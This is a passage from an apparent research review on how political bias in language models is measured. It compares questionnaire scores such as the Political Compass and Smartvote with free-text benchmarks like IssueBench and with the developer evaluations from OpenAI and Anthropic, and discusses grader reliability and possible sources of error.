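Differences by national origin have been harder to find. In his Smartvote study of 66 models, Barmettler found no significant relation between a model's position and its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Exler and colleagues compared only one Chinese and one American model, whose scores differed by 1.8 points. Barmettler also found that newer versions were no further left than their predecessors. Of 12 pairs, six moved left and six moved right, though a test with so few pairs could have detected only a strong trend. He didn't test the effect of model size. Agreement among the leading models of 19 families was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% among members of the same Swiss party.

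### Measurements on recent models

Barmettler's study is also the broadest recent use of direct questions. It includes GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and all 66 models fell into a narrow region left of the parliament's center. He asked every question in German at temperature 0 and left out models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. This excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 83.6%, so the result doesn't cover its leanings.

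A different method shows larger differences between model families. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models play roles in 20 multi-stage political scenarios and scored them from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Claude scored 24.8, Gemini 28.4 and GPT 29.1. Grok scored −7.8, but its results varied so much between scenarios that this was not significantly different from zero.

Leading 2026 models appear to have no published political scores from a battery or a sequential questionnaire, and no model released after 2024 appears to have a published bias score from questionnaire modelling. The closest recent work measures how well models fill in people's missing survey answers. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral 4 Small on this task. The models did not always beat a much simpler method based on how similar the questions are in meaning, and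 their performance depended heavily on the survey and on how many answers were already known.

A replication of questionnaire modelling on current models should therefore include that simpler method as a baseline, along with direct questions to the same models about the seven value statements. A very capable model will probably get a bias score near zero whatever it says when asked for its own view, because high accuracy leaves little room for bias.

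## Whether questionnaire answers carry over to free text

Even a stable and well-understood questionnaire score may be a poor guide to the essays, summaries and explanations that users usually read. Researchers have therefore compared the questionnaire options models pick with the texts they write.

### When models don't have to choose

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given the Political Compass to language models. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. To see how much such prompts matter, the researchers gave ten models the 62 propositions and the options but no instruction to choose.

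Most of the models rarely picked an option when they weren't forced to. Three of the four OpenAI versions never did, and the fourth did so once. The smallest Llama 2 model picked one for 6.5% of the propositions, while two versions of Mistral 7B did so for 71.0% and 75.8%. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and 22 argued for one side. Only six were refusals. For most of these models, then, a score based on forced choices describes behavior that was rare without that pressure.

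The effect of insisting on a choice also varied by model. The Llama 2 models picked an option when plainly instructed to, but mostly stopped doing so when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The two GPT-4 versions hardly ever picked an option under any of the prompts.

All ten models are now old. Barmettler could include 66 of the 72 newer models he tried on Smartvote, but he told them to give one of four answers and nothing else, so his study doesn't show how current models respond without that instruction.

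### From agreement to disagreement

Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write about each proposition, for example in a post for a personal blog. They used ten versions of this request and compared the results with the answers to ten wordings of the multiple-choice question. The writing prompts still told the model to take a clear stance, so this experiment isolates the effect of the format. GPT-4 classified the texts as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels at least 99% of the time.

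On about a third of the propositions, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. The counts in the last two rows follow from the published percentages.

| | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from agreeing to disagreeing | 19 of 62 | 23 of 62 |
| Changed from disagreeing to agreeing | 0 | 0 |
| Economic changes that moved right | 4 of 6 | 7 of 10 |
| Social changes that moved in the libertarian direction | 11 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

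Röttger and colleagues conclude that both models were generally more right-leaning and libertarian in free text, but a general tendency to disagree would produce much the same pattern. Disagreement is the right-wing answer on half of the economic items, so that tendency alone should have moved about eight of the 16 changed economic answers to the right, and 11 moved that way. The social items split 31 to 12. If disagreement is the libertarian answer on the 31, about 19 of the 26 changed social answers should have moved in the libertarian direction, and 20 did.

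Debevc and colleagues place a model that always strongly disagrees toward the authoritarian end, but they have probably reversed the sign. In another of their tests, they told models to accept each statement's premise. The models became more willing to go along with the statements, and all 12 model variants moved in the authoritarian direction. If the sign is reversed, a model that picks "Strongly disagree" only because it comes first would look too libertarian, not too authoritarian, as described earlier.

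The models' free-text answers still depended on how the request was worded. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 propositions across the ten writing requests, compared with 23 in multiple choice. Mistral did so on 10, compared with 14. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a model that disagrees with nearly everything has fewer chances to contradict itself.

In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) found the same shift toward disagreement in Llama 3. They collected 156,240 responses to the Political Compass from six fairly small models, using 420 prompts that varied the instruction and the kind of person the model was to play. Half of the instructions offered the four options and half left the answer open. The gap between the two formats was smallest when the model played someone on the left.

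They interpret this as further evidence of a left-leaning default. It is suggestive, but a persona can also close the gap by making one answer obvious in either format.

Wright and colleagues also examined the reasons the models gave. They grouped similar sentences from about 70,000 open answers and found 584 recurring arguments, or *tropes*. One was that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances. On questions of social values, 32 tropes appeared whether the model was playing someone on the left, on the right or at either extreme, even though it chose sharply different options in these roles. A questionnaire would record the difference in stance but miss the shared arguments that a user would read.

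### Writing first and choosing afterwards

Debevc and colleagues tested a format halfway between a questionnaire and free text. The model first writes a reply to a Political Compass proposition in English. The researchers then add a cue such as "Final answer key:" and read the probabilities the model assigns to the four options. This lets the model explain or qualify its view before the researchers convert it to a score.

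The average position was 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian in ordinary chat than in direct multiple choice, on axes that run from −10 to 10. The uncertainty intervals for both shifts include zero. When the Qwen models reasoned first, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points.

These figures are rough because only 12 prompt configurations per model were identical in the chat and multiple-choice designs. The 0.33-point shift mentioned earlier for Qwen's reasoning mode is much smaller and comes from many more matched prompts, so reasoning is unlikely to explain most of the difference between 0.65 and 1.91. Some of that difference may come from the mix of models, since the reasoning results cover only Qwen and the ordinary chat results also cover Gemma.

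The conversion mostly worked. When the written reply and the chosen option were both clear, they matched 95% of the time, although the figure for the smallest Gemma model was 75%.

The economic score shifted left in this experiment and right in the one by Röttger and colleagues, so you can't estimate a written score by adding a standard amount to a multiple-choice one. Both experiments also stay close to the questionnaire by asking models to respond to Political Compass propositions, which few users do.

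### Realistic writing requests

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from 1.77 million opening messages in real conversations, which they filtered to extract 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every version of each issue with every template gives 2.49 million prompts, of which they used a sample of 636,000.

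They collected five texts per prompt from each of eight models released in 2024. Llama 3.1 70B then rated each text on a five-step scale from only positive to only negative about the issue, or marked it as a refusal. Its ratings sometimes mixed up "only" and "mostly", but almost never marked a positive text as negative.

With neutral wording, every model took the same stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues. It was consistently neutral on 69 of these, such as the ethics of abortion, and consistently positive or negative on the other 111. Nearly everyone would want a negative text on some of the issues it was negative about, such as racism and domestic violence. But it was also consistently positive about contested issues, such as gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions.

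Part of this may come from how IssueBench names the issues. A blog post about "the reduction of carbon emissions" will tend to describe a goal and its benefits, while a post about restrictions on fossil fuels might have a different balance. IssueBench varies the request thousands of times but keeps one neutral name for each issue, so averaging across requests can't remove the effect of the name.

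Röttger and colleagues compared the texts with voters' opinions using answers from iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political issues. For each issue, they subtracted the share of negative texts from the share of positive ones, and did the same with votes for and against, which gave scores from −1 to 1. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 matching issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. This supports the general finding from questionnaires, where Törnberg and Schimmel also found models closer to Democrats on most questions that divide the parties.

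Differences between models carried over less well. The 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 were far apart on the Political Compass in the study by Gurgurov and colleagues, but in IssueBench, models of different sizes from the same family expressed almost identical stances, with an average divergence below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two least similar of the eight models differed by only 0.02. The average covers many issues that don't divide left from right, so it could hide some partisan differences, but models can evidently differ by several points on the Compass without differing visibly in their writing.

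The effect of model size can even appear to reverse between questionnaires and free text. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles to summarise, then measured the leaning of the summaries. The smallest Gemma 3 model produced fairly balanced summaries and the larger ones produced summaries further to the right, but on the Political Compass the larger models leaned further left. The Llama 3 models, which usually score left of centre on questionnaires, produced right-leaning summaries about half the time, compared with a third if the summaries were evenly split between left, centre and right. A summary depends heavily on which parts of the source text a model selects, and that selection may have little to do with the side the model takes when asked.

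### How strongly scores and text correlate

The most direct correlations concern values and personality, not politics. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared two profiles for each of eight open models. The first came from standard questionnaires. The second came from the probabilities the model gave to possible replies to 104 real requests for advice, opinions or ideas. Each request had five possible replies, which earlier tests on 681 people had linked to particular values and traits. If a model gives high probability to replies linked to benevolence, for example, benevolence ranks high in its second profile.

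The table gives the average rank correlations between profiles, where 1 means the same order of values or traits and 0 means no relation.

| Profiles compared | Ten values | Five personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Reply probabilities and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Reply probabilities and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

People's questionnaire scores helped predict which replies they identified with, so the two measures are at least partly related. Telling a model to answer as a member of a demographic group shifted its questionnaire answers in human-like ways, but the probabilities it assigned to the replies didn't shift to match.

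The averages are more informative than the results for single models, which ranged from −0.80 to 0.90 for personality, because with only five traits to rank, correlations between unrelated profiles would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The method also scores replies that somebody else wrote, so it doesn't measure what a model would write unprompted. When the researchers mixed the five replies with ten of the model's own, the most probable of the five typically ranked fourth of the fifteen, which suggests that the replies were at least plausible.

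These results weaken a common defence of the Political Compass. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using it partly because earlier research found that models lean the same way on many political tests. That finding shows agreement between questionnaires, like the 0.74 in the first row, which can be high even when questionnaire answers agree poorly with other behaviour.

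The correlations above show whether a single model ranks its values in the same order under two methods. A buyer comparing chatbots would need to know whether the model with the more left-wing score also writes the more left-wing text. Barmettler's comparison of Smartvote positions with referendum votes comes closer to testing this and found no clear link, but the votes were single words rather than free text.

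His referendum results may also partly reflect memory. The prompts gave the title and date of each vote, and GPT-5.4 chose the winning side 97.9% of the time. A model trained on the results could reproduce them without evaluating the proposal, which would bring its answers closer to the positions of whichever parties usually win. Removing the dates wouldn't be enough, because the titles identify the votes. Referendums held after a model's training data ends would be a better test.

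### Assigned politics in other tasks

If a model's politics affect its work, assigning it different politics should change the work. Debevc and colleagues tested this by having their eight models play political characters while doing two classification tasks.

In the first task, the models judged whether 13,320 texts were hate speech against a particular group. The assigned political position and its wording each shifted the average probability of "hate speech" by no more than about 0.13. But the same kind of instruction could move a model across most of the Political Compass. Gemma 3 12B, for example, went from −7.42 on the economic axis as a Marxist to +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. Accuracy depended more on the model and the target group. It was generally best for texts about LGBTQ+ people and worst for texts about women.

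In the second task, the models decided whether each of 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative attitude toward its subject. Playing a left-wing, right-wing, libertarian or authoritarian character lowered their accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, and playing a centrist lowered it by about 3. With only 30 topics, the differences between the political sides are too small to interpret.

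Neither task involves writing, and an assigned character isn't the same as a model's default lean. It would be more relevant to test whether a model's own Compass position predicts how well it detects hate speech against each group, which Debevc and colleagues have left for a later revision.

### How developers measure political bias

Two leading developers published evaluations in late 2025, and both used open-ended prompts. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) rejects multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass because they cover only a small part of everyday use and miss the ways bias can appear in a conversation. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five per topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. One neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian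 concerns and economic interests.

GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, graded the replies from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully than another without being asked to;
- declining to discuss a political question without good reason.

The average bias scores were low. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

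The third fault on the list makes these scores hard to compare with questionnaire results. OpenAI's evaluation penalises a model for presenting an opinion as its own, which a model does when it obeys an instruction to agree or disagree. A model could therefore do well on this evaluation by not stating opinions and still score far to the left on the Political Compass when forced to choose.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure depends on how often politics comes up as well as how often the model's political responses show bias. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

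Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's responses to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, where the prompts in each pair approach the same topic from opposing sides. One might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a Democratic health policy and the other for an essay in favour of a Republican one. The prompts also ask for stories, jokes and assessments of evidence, because people of different political leanings might want any of these, and a questionnaire can't test how a model handles such requests.

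Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. The main measure, *even-handedness*, is whether both replies are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader separately recorded whether replies acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused. Because each reply is compared with the reply to the opposing request, the method doesn't require a fixed political centre or a reference population.

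Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The Claude models ran with their usual system prompt, which includes an instruction to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic notes that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, because readers might distrust a developer that grades its own models with its own model. The two graders agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human raters in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The 66% therefore depends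 partly on how strictly the grader treats evasive replies.

A model can also score high on even-handedness and still show the kind of lean that IssueBench measures. For example, it could write equally good essays for and against a carbon tax on request, but favour the tax whenever someone asks for an essay without naming a side.

### The case for questionnaires

Questionnaires take much less computation than free-text tests. One pass through the Political Compass takes 62 short answers, and even the 300 configurations of Debevc and colleagues take 18,600 per model and level of precision. The reduced form of IssueBench needs about 3.2 million texts per model, and another model has to read them all.

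Classifying free-text answers introduces errors of its own. The model that Wright and colleagues used to classify open answers was right 87% of the time. Faulborn and colleagues got more reliable labels by discarding every reply their classifier was unsure about, which removed about a third of their data. If unclear replies tend to be more moderate, discarding them could make a model's opinions look firmer than they are.

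Questionnaires also make it easier to compare models with people. Millions of people have answered the World Values Survey, Pew's polls and Smartvote, and a model can answer in the same format, but few people have written thousands of blog posts on set political topics. IssueBench could match only 20 of its 212 issues to voter data, and those data were also answers to yes/no questions.

Researchers who simulate survey respondents, as Ahnert and colleagues did, want a model to answer questionnaires as people do. For this purpose, it doesn't matter what the model would write in an essay.

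The two approaches can also be combined. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which studies how models respond to politically loaded terms and premises, uses a five-point agreement scale because the numbers are easy to compare across conditions and with earlier work. It then repeats the tests with open answers, which are closer to normal use and don't encourage agreement the way the scale does. Researchers can use a quick questionnaire to find possible effects, then test a smaller number of realistic requests to see whether those effects reach users.

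### From predicting answers to ordinary writing

Questionnaire modelling is further from ordinary writing than direct questions are. Haller and colleagues see it as an advantage that sixty examples concentrate the model's probability on "yes" and "no". This makes the prediction easier to score but also removes the explanations, qualifications and refusals that a user would normally see. The score describes how a model completes other people's questionnaires, and nobody seems to have tested whether it predicts anything about the model's essays or summaries.

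A model's questionnaire answers could plausibly be linked to what it writes in free text. A model that underestimates how many politicians support the free market might also leave out the best arguments for it. The method may be most relevant to chatbots that remember their users, because a model that has seen someone's opinions on pensions and health insurance may guess that person's view on state security and write to match it. Accurate guesses could make this problem worse, because a model with a bias score of zero might use them to tell each user what they already think.

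A direct test would use several hundred realistic writing requests on the subject of each of the seven value statements, and compare the stance of each model's texts with that model's bias scores and direct answers. It would need many more models than the eight in the original experiment.
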